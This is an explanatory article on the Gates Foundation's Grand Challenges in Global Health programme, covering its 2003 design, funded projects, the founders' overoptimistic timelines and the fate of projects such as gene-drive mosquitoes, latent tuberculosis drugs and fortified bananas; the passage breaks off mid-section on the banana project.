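# The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges in Global Health and the overoptimism of targeted science

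## What was Grand Challenges in Global Health, and how was it meant to work?

Grand Challenges in Global Health was a medical research programme that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, announced in January 2003. His philanthropy, the Gates Foundation, supplied nearly all of the money. The programme named fourteen scientific obstacles to better health in poor countries, invited scientists anywhere in the world to propose ways past them, and ended up paying for 44 projects at a cost of about $450 million. Several teams set out to make vaccines that survive tropical heat. Another wanted to stop mosquitoes from passing on dengue, a viral fever. (The foundation later gave similar names to other grant schemes, such as Grand Challenges Explorations, which began in 2008 and made much smaller grants.)

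This kind of research is called targeted science, or a directed programme. The funder starts from a stated problem and looks for teams to solve it, whereas in academic research scientists usually pick the question and ask a funder to support them. By 2010 Gates was saying that the foundation had been naive about how long the work would take.

### The announcement and the assumption behind it

Gates announced the programme on 26 January 2003 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a yearly gathering of political and business leaders, and pledged $200 million. That October, Harold Varmus, Richard Klausner and others running the programme explained it in *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (2003), a paper in the journal *Science*. They said their model was David Hilbert, a mathematician who drew up a list of 23 unsolved problems around 1900, and they credited his list with spurring major advances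 in mathematics. Varmus, a Nobel laureate and former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the American government's medical research agency), chaired the programme's scientific board. Klausner ran global health at the foundation.

The *Science* article states the founding assumption that, with more encouragement and money, the science of the day could remove some of the obstacles to faster progress against the diseases of poor countries. This assumption rested on the view that these diseases had been neglected. The Gates Foundation's *$200 Million Grant to Accelerate Research on "Grand Challenges" in Global Health* (2003) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of medical research went to the diseases behind 90 percent of the world's health burden. If a problem has stayed unsolved because few good scientists have worked on it, paying good scientists to do so should bring results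 fairly quickly.

Two years later, Gates put the strong form of this case to the world's health ministers. Scientists had won Nobel Prizes in the early 1900s for finding the causes of tuberculosis and malaria, but a century later neither disease had an effective vaccine. Gates (2005) argued in *2005 World Health Assembly* that this was because "we haven't put our scientific intelligence to this task." He rejected the other explanation, that the problem was unsolvable. The argument from neglect does not account for a third possibility, that such problems are solvable but take a long time to solve.

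### Big problems and roadblocks

In May 2003 the board asked the world's health researchers to suggest an innovation in science or technology that would clear away a "critical barrier" holding back work on a major health problem of poor countries. The innovation had to look feasible and likely to have a global impact. Varmus and colleagues admit that the board struggled over the definition. They distinguished a grand challenge from "big problems", such as HIV/AIDS, malnutrition or the lack of access to medical care. In the programme's vocabulary, a roadblock is a particular scientific or technical obstacle on a "critical path", a sequence of steps that someone can describe in advance, leading from present knowledge to better health.

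Klausner distinguished problems from grand challenges more sharply in remarks to Walgate, reported in *Gates Foundation picks 14 grand challenges for global disease research*: "AIDS is a problem but it is not a grand challenge." Even finding an AIDS vaccine did not qualify, though removing the bottleneck that stood in the way of one did. He said many suggestions failed because nobody could turn them into critical paths.

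The second of the fourteen challenges illustrates the distinction. The big problem was that 27 million children a year in developing countries were missing basic immunisations. One of its many causes is the cold chain, the series of refrigerators and cool boxes that carries a vaccine from factory to clinic. According to Grand Challenges in Global Health's *Prepare Vaccines that Do Not Require Refrigeration*, the roadblock was that childhood vaccines need constant cooling but must not freeze, and keeping the chain intact to the point of use is difficult and very expensive. In 2005 Grand Challenges in Global Health estimated that 151 million doses delivered to developing countries would spoil that year because they were not properly refrigerated. The challenge was to find general methods of protecting any vaccine against both heat and freezing, and so make vaccines thermostable, meaning that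 they keep their strength without a refrigerator.

The critical path starts with a stabilising method that yields a vaccine able to travel without ice. The vaccine then reaches villages that have no electricity, and fewer children there go unprotected. Only the first step is a laboratory problem; the others depend on manufacturers, regulators and health ministries. Varmus and colleagues describe this sort of path as "imagined".

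### How the board arrived at fourteen

Between 1 May and 20 July 2003, the call drew 1,048 submissions from 75 countries. The board's executive committee sorted them, merged those that were closely related, and wrote up each candidate in a fixed format covering its background, roadblock, challenge, and likely benefits. The full board, 20 scientists and public health experts from 13 countries, then met for two days in August. Two or more members presented each candidate, everyone discussed it, and the board made every decision by oral consensus. Members asked whether the roadblock was difficult and discrete, whether it would attract proposals worth funding, and whether enough people were already working on it. They also asked how many diseases a solution would affect and whether it would suit poorer places.

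Klausner told the meeting that coming up with new questions and identifying the roadblocks had proved very difficult, according to *GCGH*, a summary that one of the programme's administrators sent to the board (Jordan 2003). Members dropped some topics because they doubted the impact and others because they thought nobody could yet define a challenge there. Julie Gerberding, who headed the US Centers for Disease Control, wondered how the board would measure the programme's success, and the Thai scientist Yongyuth Yuthavong advised building in ways to evaluate it from the beginning, but the summary records no agreed measure.

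The open call may have shaped the list less than one would expect from the number of submissions. The January press release had already named dormant tuberculosis, mosquitoes that cannot transmit disease, and combinations of micronutrients as possible challenges. The science journalist Dickson reported in May 2003 that the call for ideas gave heat-stable vaccine ingredients as another example. All four appear in the final list in some form. The overlap may also have arisen because board members and outside researchers knew the same fields and saw the same gaps.

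The board published its list on 17 October 2003. The Gates Foundation's *Fourteen Grand Challenges in Global Health Announced in $200 Million Initiative* arranges the challenges under seven goals. The grant figures listed with them below come from the project list that Grand Challenges in Global Health issued in June 2005.

| Goal | Challenge (shortened) | Grants offered | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
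| Improve childhood vaccines | 1. Single-dose vaccines for use soon after birth | 2 | 20.4 |
| | 2. Vaccines that need no refrigeration | 3 | 14.6 |
| | 3. Needle-free delivery | 5 | 38.0 |
| Create new vaccines | 4. Reliable tests, for instance in mice, of vaccines made from weakened live microbes | 3 | 27.9 |
| | 5. How to design antigens (the parts of a vaccine that the immune system recognises) so that they protect | 4 | 57.2 |
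| | 6. Which immune responses give protection | 6 | 81.6 |
| Control insects that carry disease | 7. A genetic strategy to deplete or disable them | 4 | 37.7 |
| | 8. A chemical strategy to do the same | 3 | 16.2 |
| Improve nutrition | 9. A full range of absorbable nutrients in one staple crop | 4 | 36.8 |
| Improve drug treatment of infectious diseases | 10. Drugs and delivery systems that make resistance less likely | 2 | 10.7 |
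| Cure latent and chronic infections | 11. Therapies for latent (dormant) infections | 1 | 20.0 |
| | 12. Immunological methods for chronic infections | 4 | 41.2 |
| Measure health in developing countries | 13. Ways to assess the health of a whole population | 1 | 18.8 |
| | 14. Ways to test one person for several conditions on the spot | 1 | 15.4 |

None of the fourteen challenges is about a single disease, because the board wanted obstacles that held back work on several diseases at once. Infectious disease still dominates the list. Varmus and colleagues give two reasons. Infections account for the widest health gaps between rich and poor countries, and their causes are well known, so the obstacles are easier to describe. The second reason follows from the method, since a programme that selects obstacles that can be described will lean towards fields whose problems are already well understood.

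The largest share of the money, about $167 million of the $436 million on offer, went to the goal of creating new vaccines. Much of it funded research meant to produce knowledge rather than products. One team, under Francis Plummer at the University of Manitoba, was to study Kenyan sex workers who do not become infected with HIV despite repeated exposure, in the hope that their immune systems or genes would guide later vaccine and drug design. Such a project could achieve everything its grant was meant to fund without producing a new tool for clinics.

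### From 1,500 letters to 44 projects

Applicants had until 9 January 2004 to send a letter of intent. More than 1,500 arrived, again from 75 countries, and the programme then invited just over 405 full proposals, according to its *Announcement to Awards*. Seven panels, with more than 150 technical experts in total, judged how likely each proposal was to solve its challenge, based on the technical approach and the team's qualifications and management. The executive committee and staff of the two foundations involved used the panels' comments to recommend projects for negotiation. In June 2005 the programme offered 43 grants, about one for every 35 letters. The *Science* article had given around October 2004 as the expected date for awards, about eight months earlier.

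The grants were generous by the standards of academic research. Universities, companies and non-profit institutes in any country could apply for up to $20 million over five years or less. Offers averaged about $10 million and ranged from $662,000, for a Spanish project on a nasal hepatitis B vaccine, to $20 million, for an international team looking for drugs against latent tuberculosis.

At the August 2003 meeting, the board insisted on keeping the power to freeze funds if a project went badly. According to the June 2005 project list, some teams would get their full grant only if they reached interim milestones. Research managers use the term "stage gate" for a checkpoint where a project must show a stated result before it gets more money. The board used this power. Two years into the grants, Varmus (2007) told its members that one award had already ended and that a few grantees had been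 warned they might lose some or all of their funding if they kept missing milestones.

An early letter inviting scientists to join the board of Grand Challenges in Global Health gave the budget as $200 million over ten years, with room to grow if the applications were exciting enough. The $200 million went to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a non-profit that raises private money to support the NIH's work, and its staff administered the programme. In May 2005 Gates raised the commitment to $450 million, citing the quality and volume of the proposals. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, added $27.1 million and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research $4.5 million. The Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Initiative Selects 43 Groundbreaking Research Projects* (2005) values the first offers at $436.6 million, for work involving scientists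 in 33 countries.

The usual figure for the final count is 44 projects, though sources differ slightly. Grand Challenges in Global Health (2005) reports an increase, shortly after the first awards, to 45 grants worth $458 million. The programme's own history gives 44, as do Singer, Taylor and colleagues (2007), who worked with the grantees, in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*.

### What the design left out

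Varmus and colleagues write that their definition excluded broad field-building and the "exploratory research that usually underlies breakthroughs", since every proposal had to describe a path past a known bottleneck. That is a remarkable thing for the founders of a breakthrough programme to write, whether or not the exclusion was a mistake. In practice, the programme did fund some fundamental research, as long as it was aimed at a named obstacle. The latent tuberculosis team, for example, was to begin by studying the basic biology of how the infection lies dormant.

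It also left out capacity building, such as more biomedical laboratories in developing countries and more professional training in global health. The founders considered this important but outside their remit, although Varmus told the August meeting that some of it might come about as an indirect benefit. The board also put off non-communicable diseases and clean water because no convincing challenge had emerged, but it intended to hold workshops on them.

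Critics noticed the gaps at once. André de Francisco, a public health specialist in Geneva, told Walgate that health systems research, the study of how clinics, staff and supplies get care to people, should have ranked higher. Roy Anderson, an epidemiologist on the board, answered that other Gates programmes were already working on delivery. That is a fair reply for existing treatments, which those programmes deliver, but it leaves open who would deliver the new inventions. In an editorial that welcomed the programme, Dickson (2003) recalled President Nixon's "War on Cancer" of 1971 and warned of the "long and slippery path" between the research laboratory and the chemist's shop.

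### Proof of concept, translation and adoption

Unlike Hilbert's mathematical problems, which are solved once mathematicians accept a proof, a way of stabilising vaccines helps nobody until a child receives a vaccine stabilised that way.

The first stretch of the path ends at proof of concept, the first evidence that an idea works, usually in a laboratory or a small trial. Abraham Sonenshein's team at Tufts University, which had $5 million under the refrigeration challenge, planned to enclose childhood vaccines in harmless bacterial spores that resist heat. Proof of concept might be an experiment showing that a spore vaccine still protects laboratory animals after weeks in a warm room. The next stage is translation. NCATS's *Transforming Translational Science*, a factsheet from the NIH centre that specialises in the subject, defines it broadly as turning observations into interventions that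 improve health. For a vaccine, translation means human trials, a regulator's approval and a factory that can make the product reliably. Adoption is the use of the finished product by the people or organisations it was made for. In this case, a ministry would buy the spore vaccine, and health workers would mix it with water and give it to children.

The founders knew about this distance and asked for "deliverable technologies", which had to be effective, cheap to produce, easy to distribute and simple to use. Gates told the ministers that delivery "should never be an afterthought". Project teams drew up global access plans for getting the results to poor countries. In November 2005 the foundation also funded a group under Peter Singer at the University of Toronto to advise the projects on ethical, social and cultural questions and to study what would help communities take up the new technologies.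 In its first year the group worked with 24 of the 44 projects. Its members also interviewed 70 experts from developing countries about what decides whether a health technology gets from "lab to village". *A Visual Dashboard for Moving Health Technologies From “Lab to Village”* (Masum and Singer, 2007) sorts the answers into four categories, which are finance, politics, science, and ethics, society and culture. A research grant acts directly only on the science.

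The grants also did not last long enough to cover the whole path. When the board met in October 2007, Varmus reported general agreement that the funders would probably not renew them for a second term. A team close to a significant result might get another year or two, but the rest would usually have to look elsewhere for money. A vaccine group that reached proof of concept in its fifth year would therefore have to start looking for a new funder just when it needed to begin human trials.

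## What did the founders expect, and when did they say they had been wrong?

The founders of Grand Challenges in Global Health published a list of problems, a budget and a five-year limit on each grant, but no target date for a new vaccine or a better crop. Their expectations about timing are known mostly from remarks Gates made in 2010 and later about his earlier hopes. Their views on how many projects would succeed are better documented, because Gates gave a reporter a figure within months of the first grants.

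### Hopes without dates, 2003 to 2005

Varmus made the first public forecast in October 2003, when the board released its fourteen challenges. He said in the Gates Foundation's announcement that solving any one of them could have a dramatic effect on health in the developing world, and that "we hope to solve several in the course of this new initiative." He did not say how long the initiative would last, or whether a challenge would count as solved when a method worked in the laboratory or only when a product was in use, which can be decades later.

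The founders were also unclear about how much failure they expected. In the *Science* article, which Grand Challenges in Global Health posted on its website, Varmus and his co-authors hoped for "unexpected and even radical solutions" but also saw advantages in those with "a high likelihood of being successful". Elias Zerhouni, who directed the NIH and sat on the board, sounded confident when the Gates Foundation announced the grants in June 2005: "Many of these research projects will succeed." He was more guarded at a press briefing on the same awards (*Grand Challenges in Global Health Media Briefing*). He conceded that, given the risks, some projects might not bear fruit, but he thought the impact would be enormous "if only a few did".

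Klausner told *Forbes* (Corcoran, 2005) that the NIH would probably have turned these projects down as too risky and too ambitious, "and that's exactly what we wanted." Corcoran wrote that the winners would have to invent technology on a deadline. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate with a $13.9 million grant, told her that standard research programmes, unlike this one, were about learning and "not about producing things". *Forbes* readers could reasonably have concluded that products would arrive before the grants ended, although nobody had promised that.

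When the grantees gathered in Seattle that December, Gates said he expected most of the projects to fail. "Eighty percent of these are likely to be dead ends," he told McNeil (2005) in *Better Bananas, Nicer Mosquitoes*, a *New York Times* report, adding that even a 10 percent hit rate would make the whole effort worthwhile. By his estimate, about nine of the 44 projects would not be dead ends, and a 10 percent hit rate would mean four or five hits. He did not say what counted as a hit or when he expected the first one.

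### The admissions of 2010

Most of the first grants were running out when the scientists met again in Seattle in autumn 2010. Just before the meeting, Gates (2010), in *Discovery Science*, reviewed the five years cheerfully. He praised James Baker of the University of Michigan, who had developed nasal-drop vaccines that do not need constant refrigeration. He was pleased that other grantees had found commercial partners, and he thought even the scientific failures had taught useful lessons, but he did not mention any delays.

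Tachi Yamada, who by then ran global health at the foundation, was blunter at the meeting. He said of the earliest days, "honestly I don't know if we knew what we were doing", and recalled giving money away as fast as possible (Doughton, 2010, *Gates Foundation scales back 'grand' plan for global health*, *Seattle Times*). He was talking about strategy, and he also said that the programme's ambitions had been justified. Brett Finlay, a grantee and molecular biologist at the University of British Columbia whose team had found a potential drug for severe malaria, told Doughton that many of the problems were too hard for anyone to expect solutions in five years.

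Gates himself admitted to misjudgment in an interview with McNeil (2010), *Five Years In, Gauging Impact of Gates Grants*, published on 20 December 2010. He said several times that "we were naïve when we began", according to the Deccan Herald's reprint. His example was vaccines that need no refrigeration. He had thought "we'll have a bunch of thermostable vaccines by 2010", but he said the foundation was not even close, and "I'd be surprised if we have even one by 2015." He had also thought that some of the programme's projects "would be saving lives by now", and he now expected that in about ten years.

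Gates had originally estimated that the first lives would be saved five years after the first grants were made in 2005. His new estimate was fifteen years. He attributed the delay to clinical trials, low-cost manufacturing and acceptance in poor countries, which all come after the laboratory work. Several scientists at the meeting told McNeil that Gates had underestimated the time because he came from software, where computing power keeps doubling, while biology moves slowly. That may explain Gates's optimism, but it does less to explain why Varmus, who had spent his career in biology, hoped to solve several of the challenges.

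### The tenth anniversary, October 2014

Four years later Gates made the same admission to nearly 1,000 people in Seattle. He used the word "naive" four times to describe himself and the foundation, according to HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates' 'Grand Challenges'*, a reprint of Doughton's *Seattle Times* report of that December. "I was pretty naive about how long that process would take," he said. He now admitted that he had underestimated some of the science too. He and his team had also thought too little about what it takes to introduce a technology where millions of people lack clean water and medical care.

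Gates repeated the point that month in an article, *How can philanthropy transform medicine?* He wrote that the foundation was "not as far along as I hoped a decade ago" because the road from proof of concept to distribution was "even slower and harder than I thought". He added that he would be delighted if, five years later, 20 percent of the initial projects were "being deployed and saving lives". This is the founders' only statement that combines a number, a date and a clear test, although it expresses a hope rather than a prediction.

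His new hope was also ambitious, though he had just called himself naive. In 2010 he had expected the first lives to be saved around 2020, and now he hoped that about nine projects would be in use by late 2019. A few days before the meeting, Steven Buchsbaum, a deputy director at the foundation, had published its own tally of the 44 projects in *How Do We Measure the Value of Grand Challenges?* (2014). Buchsbaum counted nine on a path towards development, meaning that they had shown proof of concept and were moving on to become products. To fulfil the hope, all nine would have to come into use within five years, unless a project outside that group recovered.

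Doughton concluded in the *Seattle Times* that no project funded under the Grand Challenges name had so far done much to save lives or improve health in poor countries. A science writer who interviewed Buchsbaum at the anniversary meeting also found no marketable results or major breakthroughs so far, according to Nerdist's *How Bill Gates Has Been Quietly Trying To Transform Global Health*, although Buchsbaum told him that the project to stop mosquitoes from spreading dengue was "really close". Varmus urged the foundation to evaluate the programme critically. He asked whether it had been a success and answered, "We don't know."

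HeraldNet also reported a more basic objection from David McCoy, a public health expert at Queen Mary University of London. He argued that the programme did harm mainly by drawing attention to new inventions and away from the barriers that keep existing treatments from patients. HeraldNet's one example of a faster result came from the American government's aid agency, which had copied the Grand Challenges model. The agency estimated that a cheap antiseptic gel for newborns' umbilical cords had already saved 5,000 lives in Nepal, though it was assessing its own programme. Its head, Raj Shah, said his staff had designed their version for quick impact.

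Doughton judged the results against a $1 billion investment, which covered more than the 44 projects. The Gates Foundation (2014) described the original programme as a $450 million initiative. *A new challenge* (The Economist, 2014) applied the $1 billion figure to the original programme and Grand Challenges Explorations together. Explorations began as a five-year, $100 million scheme, according to *Gates Foundation Changes Strategy for Global Health Research* (Mungcal, 2010). The two opening budgets account for a little over half of the $1 billion. The rest presumably went on later rounds, follow-on grants and other calls under the same name, such as one for new kinds of toilet.

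The distinction soon got lost. NCRP's *The New Grand Challenges* (2015), a critique from an American group that monitors charitable foundations, said that roughly a quarter of a million dollars a day had gone to "one of 43 special projects" since 2004. That would be more than $900 million over ten years, about twice what the original grants cost. Doughton's verdict on lives saved does not depend on the larger sum, since it covered both the old and new projects.

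### Later accounts, 2016 and 2023

The foundation next commented on how long discoveries take in the foreword to its *Grand Challenges in Global Health Retrospective (2005-2015)* (2016), a collection of essays on some of the original projects. "People tend to underestimate how long new discoveries will take," it wrote, and also how revolutionary they will be. The foreword presents Gates's own mistake as a general human tendency, and it calls what began as a programme of five-year grants a "generations-long process". It also promises that money spent on innovation in general is certain to be repaid many times over, but it gives no date, so nobody can ever show the promise to be wrong.

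Gates returned to the subject of failure at the programme's twentieth anniversary in Dakar. In *Grand Challenges Annual Meeting 2023*, Gates (2023) said, "We always expected that most Grand Challenges projects would fail," and added that a perfect record would have meant the funders were taking too few risks. He was referring to a family of schemes that had by then supported about 4,000 projects. He acknowledged that one of the early projects had gone slowly, but he did not repeat his admission, made in 2010 and 2014, that he had misjudged how long the work would take.

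### How the dated forecasts turned out

| Forecast | When Gates stated it | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number of thermostable vaccines | Recalled in December 2010 | 2010 | Wrong. There were none, and the foundation was "not even close". |
| Some projects saving lives | Recalled in December 2010 | 2010 | Wrong. There were still none in late 2014. |
| Probably not even one thermostable vaccine | December 2010 | 2015 | Apparently right for the programme's own projects, few of which were heading for development in late 2014. |
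| The first projects saving lives | December 2010 | About 2020 | At best roughly right, and on the strength of the dengue project, which was still entering large trials in late 2016. |
| 20 percent of the first projects (about nine) in use and saving lives, as a hope | October 2014 | Late 2019 | Missed, probably by a wide margin. |

The last row needs some explanation, because the foundation does not appear to have published a count of the projects in use in 2019. The nearest thing is an essay from August 2018. *Reflecting Back on a Grand Decade of Innovation* (Buchsbaum, 2018) reviews the whole programme and names two companies, Logistimo and Nexleaf Analytics, whose tools help health services track vaccine supplies and monitor refrigeration. It also names a device for difficult births invented by an Argentine car mechanic. All three came from later grants. Nexleaf monitors the refrigerators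 that the second of the fourteen challenges was meant to make unnecessary. Buchsbaum had also come to feel that the growing network of funders might prove more valuable than the innovations themselves, which would be a surprising view if nine of the original projects were about to start saving lives.

The examples that Gates chose in 2023 also suggest that the first grants had produced few finished products by 2019, assuming these examples were among the best results. The latent tuberculosis project had laid the groundwork for a large drug-development partnership, but the new drugs were not yet available. The project on gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild mosquito population, had reached tests in caged insects.

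The dengue project is the clearest candidate for that list. Scott O'Neill's team in Australia infected mosquitoes with Wolbachia, a common insect bacterium that makes them less able to transmit the virus. In October 2016, Gates announced $21 million from several funders for two large projects to measure its effect on disease in Latin America (Gates 2016, *Grand Challenges Annual Meeting*). Other projects had contributed knowledge or research tools by 2019, but Gates's test was practical use. On the available evidence, one project came close to meeting that test, and nothing suggests that the number was near nine.

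### Was the mistake only about time?

Gates and his foundation consistently concluded that they had correctly predicted how many projects would work but misjudged how long the work would take. In 2014 the foundation estimated that 20 percent of the projects were on track to have a real-world impact, which Gates said matched his initial expectations.

The hit rate is the share of funded projects that lead to a product in use. A duration error is a wrong forecast of how long success takes, regardless of how many projects succeed. If good projects are merely slow, a funder should plan for longer support and tell people to wait. But if fewer projects work than expected, waiting will not help, and the funder has to choose projects differently or lower its hopes.

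There is good evidence that Gates expected most projects to fail. McNeil printed the 80 percent figure in December 2005, long before anybody knew the results, which makes it less likely that "We always expected" was hindsight after a disappointment. Zerhouni's "many of these research projects will succeed" shows that the public message was more optimistic than Gates's own estimate, or at least inconsistent.

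The evidence for the original timetable is weaker, since the 2010 date for thermostable vaccines comes from what Gates recalled in 2010. He may have remembered a vague hope as a specific date. Still, the date coincides with the end of the first five-year grants, and people seldom invent expectations that make them look foolish. It seems safe to believe that he expected results much sooner than they came, but "by 2010" may not have been a forecast that the founders had worked out together.

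A bigger problem with the claim about the hit rate is that the 20 percent did not always refer to the same thing. In 2005 it was the share of projects that might not be dead ends. In November 2010 Buchsbaum told Doughton that about one-fifth were "on a pretty clear path" to an effect on health. His 2014 tally counted projects on a path towards development, and in the same month Gates used 20 percent for projects that he hoped to see in use by 2019. At that point no products, or almost none, were in use. Anyone who says the rate was in line with expectations is comparing a forecast of eventual successes with a count of projects that had not yet failed, some of which would surely fail later.

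The foundation was also judging its own programme. Buchsbaum considered the measure reasonably independent, because the foundation tried to pick the best candidates for development wherever they came from. But its choices reflected its priorities as well as the quality of the science. Robert Sievers, a chemist in Colorado, succeeded in making a measles vaccine that children could inhale as a dry powder. The foundation did not renew his grant, partly because measles was no longer a high priority. Gates estimated in 2010 that up to two-thirds of the grants had not been renewed or might not be, and in some cases this was because the foundation had changed the goal.

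The two kinds of error are also linked. A team that needs fifteen years and has money for five may fail because it is slow. Finlay's group faced this in 2010, when it had a possible malaria drug and no more money from the programme. He and his colleagues were asking each other, "How are we going to take this forward?" By underestimating the time needed, the foundation may have caused some projects to fail that would have succeeded later, and so lowered the hit rate that it believed it had predicted correctly.

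It is therefore well established that the foundation was badly wrong about how long the projects would take, but not that it was right about the hit rate. If the dengue project was the only one in use by late 2019, the hit rate at that point was about 2 percent. Gates had said in 2005 that 10 percent would be enough to justify the programme.

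## What became of the 44 projects?

The foundation's figure of 20 percent came from a count Buchsbaum published in October 2014, in which he colour-coded the 44 projects. Nine were green (20 percent), ten yellow (23 percent) and 25 red (57 percent). There is no later count, so the only way to find out where the projects stand in 2026 is to trace each one.

### What the colours meant

A project counted as green if its team produced a convincing proof of concept and the foundation then chose the idea for its own development pipeline and put more money into it, with other funders where possible. O'Neill's dengue project was green, with field trials under way. Yellow projects had not led to a product but had supplied tools or knowledge that other development projects depended on. Buchsbaum's example was the search for drugs against latent tuberculosis.

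The remaining projects were red, for various reasons. One grant had gone to a company that failed financially before finishing the work. Another had gone to Ralph Steinman, a Nobel laureate who studied dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to an invader. Buchsbaum thought Steinman's team had learned a great deal, but nobody was yet using its findings to develop a particular treatment or vaccine. If a vaccine developer had started using them a year later, the grant would presumably have been changed to yellow. Most of the projects on needle-free, heat-stable vaccines were also red, which Buchsbaum blamed on how the foundation had framed the challenge.

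Green therefore means that the foundation decided to invest. It does not measure lives saved, although Buchsbaum hoped it could serve as a proxy for them. Some projects moved ahead with money from other funders, and it is unclear how he classed them.

Buchsbaum named only three individual projects when he explained the colours. The fullest source on the rest is the retrospective that the Gates Foundation issued in 2016, which covers 14 of the 44. Michael Waldholz, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, wrote its essays for the foundation. He writes frankly about setbacks, but the foundation presumably chose projects that had achieved something, and the other 30 may have done worse on average.

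### Gene drives against malaria

Austin Burt, an evolutionary biologist at Imperial College London, won $8.9 million over five years for a plan to wipe out malaria mosquitoes by spreading a harmful gene through them. A parent normally passes a given gene to about half of its offspring, so a gene that harms its carriers tends to die out. Burt wanted to use a rare kind of gene, found in yeast and other simple organisms, that more than half of the offspring inherit. It makes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome at a specific spot. When the cell repairs the cut, it may copy the gene into the gap, and the insect then carries it on both chromosomes and passes it to nearly all its young. Biologists call this a gene drive. If the gene also disables something that females need for fertility, each generation has fewer fertile females than the last.

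Burt had worked out the mathematics by 2003. According to the Gates Foundation's *Homing Endonuclease Genes* (2016), he predicted that a small number of modified mosquitoes could become the predominant population of an area within 20 generations, or about two years. Making such a mosquito took much longer. Nobody knew whether homing endonuclease genes would work in an insect, and Burt's laboratory did not know how to redesign the enzymes they encode to cut mosquito DNA. David Baker, a protein engineer in Seattle who joined the team, had told a journalist that his laboratory could produce enzymes with new targets in six months. The researchers also tried the genes in fruit flies, expecting an easy answer, but flies were poor test animals. Burt thought that without the grant he might have tested only flies and then given up.

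The grant also paid for mosquito work in Andrea Crisanti's laboratory at Imperial, and this work went better. In 2007 the laboratory reported that the enzymes were active in mosquito cells, and in 2011 it showed that the gene could copy itself in live mosquitoes and spread through caged generations. The laboratory also tried an enzyme that shreds the X chromosome in sperm, so that nearly all the offspring are male. The embryos died in 2008, but by 2014 the team had got them to survive. When it released such males into cages at three times the number of ordinary mosquitoes, the population died out in four of five cages within six generations. These males could not yet spread the trait by themselves.

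The project sped up mainly because of CRISPR, a much easier way of cutting DNA at a chosen place, which was developed outside the programme. Gates said in 2023 that the work had gone slowly until CRISPR became available about ten years earlier. By then the foundation had added $23 million ($4 million in 2010 and $19 million in 2012), and the project, renamed Target Malaria, was setting up field sites in Mali, Burkina Faso and Uganda.

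After that the obstacles were mostly political. Target Malaria began with mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. In 2019 it released sterile males in Burkina Faso, the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa (The Independent, Uganda). In July 2025 the country's biosafety and environmental agencies approved a release of males that father mostly sons, again without a gene drive. The team released about 16,000 of them in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August. A week later the police raided the institute that ran the work, sealed its laboratories and searched the scientists and their cars for hidden mosquitoes, according to *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). The scientists killed the insects still in their insectary, and the government sent a team to spray the village with insecticide.

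On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had terminated all the project's activities in Burkina Faso. Target Malaria (2025) points out that it had the permits, an ethics committee's approval and the villages' agreement, and that the local team had worked there since 2012. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes the project as the latest of several non-governmental organisations to come under pressure from the country's military rulers. If that is right, better science or more patient consultation might not have helped.

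Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito in Africa. *Malaria control*, a SciDev.Net explainer from November 2026, still describes gene-drive research as "nearing Africa". Target Malaria had also been preparing for staged tests in Uganda, according to *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, a Think Global Health commentary from August 2026. A separate project in Tanzania, Transmission Zero, may get to the field first. Its scientists have bred local mosquitoes that block the malaria parasite, so far only inside a secure laboratory. They planned to finish their regulatory dossier by the end of 2026 so that trials could begin early in 2027, according to Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m*. The first trials would test the antimalarial trait without a gene drive.

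### Latent tuberculosis

Douglas Young, also at Imperial, had $20 million, half of it from the Wellcome Trust, to find drugs for people who carry the tuberculosis bacterium without being ill. About two billion people carried it this way, and roughly one in ten would develop the disease. Doctors could already clear a latent infection, but the treatment took nine months and many patients stopped early. Young's team started from the standard view that dormant bacteria are all in much the same state, walled off in lumps of inflamed tissue with little oxygen. On that view, a drug that blocked whatever kept them alive there should kill them.

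The Gates Foundation (2016) describes how this plan failed. The team spent about a year searching patients' lesions for the genes the bacterium used to survive, but made no progress. Novartis, a Swiss drug company, screened its library of chemicals and found some that blocked the chosen bacterial proteins, but none killed latent bacteria.

Then, in December 2006, Clifton Barry of the NIH sent Young a Christmas card with scans of a South Korean patient's lungs, which showed the structure of the lesions and how active the tissue in each one was. Young had expected the lesions to look alike, but some were very active and others showed little activity. After several months of treatment, some had become less active and others more so. JoAnne Flynn, at the University of Pittsburgh, found similar variety in monkeys with latent infections.

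There was no single dormant state for a drug to attack, so the experts had described this obstacle wrongly. That was the project's main finding. According to the Gates Foundation, Philana Ling Lin has since built on the project's scanning method to try to predict which latent infections will become active.

Gates claims more for Young's project, which he said had "laid the groundwork" for the TB Drug Accelerator, a partnership of 25 members that he considers largely responsible for the tuberculosis drugs now in development. In 2016 the foundation made a more modest claim, that the new view of the disease was "helping inform" the partnership. The foundation started the accelerator in 2007, when Young's project was only about two years old. It meant the accelerator to shorten treatment of active disease, whereas Young's grant was for latent infection. The grant seems to have changed what the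 accelerator's chemists look for, but the accelerator might well have existed without it.

The partners also missed their own deadline. They wanted to develop a three-drug combination within ten years that would cut treatment to one month. The ten years ended in 2022 at the latest, and in October 2023 Gates told an audience in Dakar that patients were still taking four antibiotics for six months.

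### Bananas and cassava

James Dale of Queensland University of Technology and Wilberforce Tushemereirwe of Uganda's National Agricultural Research Organisation set out to increase the iron and provitamin A (which the body turns into vitamin A) in Ugandan bananas. Ugandans eat about 700 grams of banana a day on average, much of it green cooking bananas, so an improved plant could reach most of the population. The programme gave the project about $6 million.

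Dale first tried a maize gene that other scientists had used in rice. It turned the leaves or the peel of the bananas golden, and Ugandans would not have accepted a cooking banana that was not green. He then took a gene from Asupina, a small banana from Papua New Guinea that contains more than 100 micrograms of provitamin A per gram. He needed 20 micrograms per gram to supply half of a person's daily requirement.

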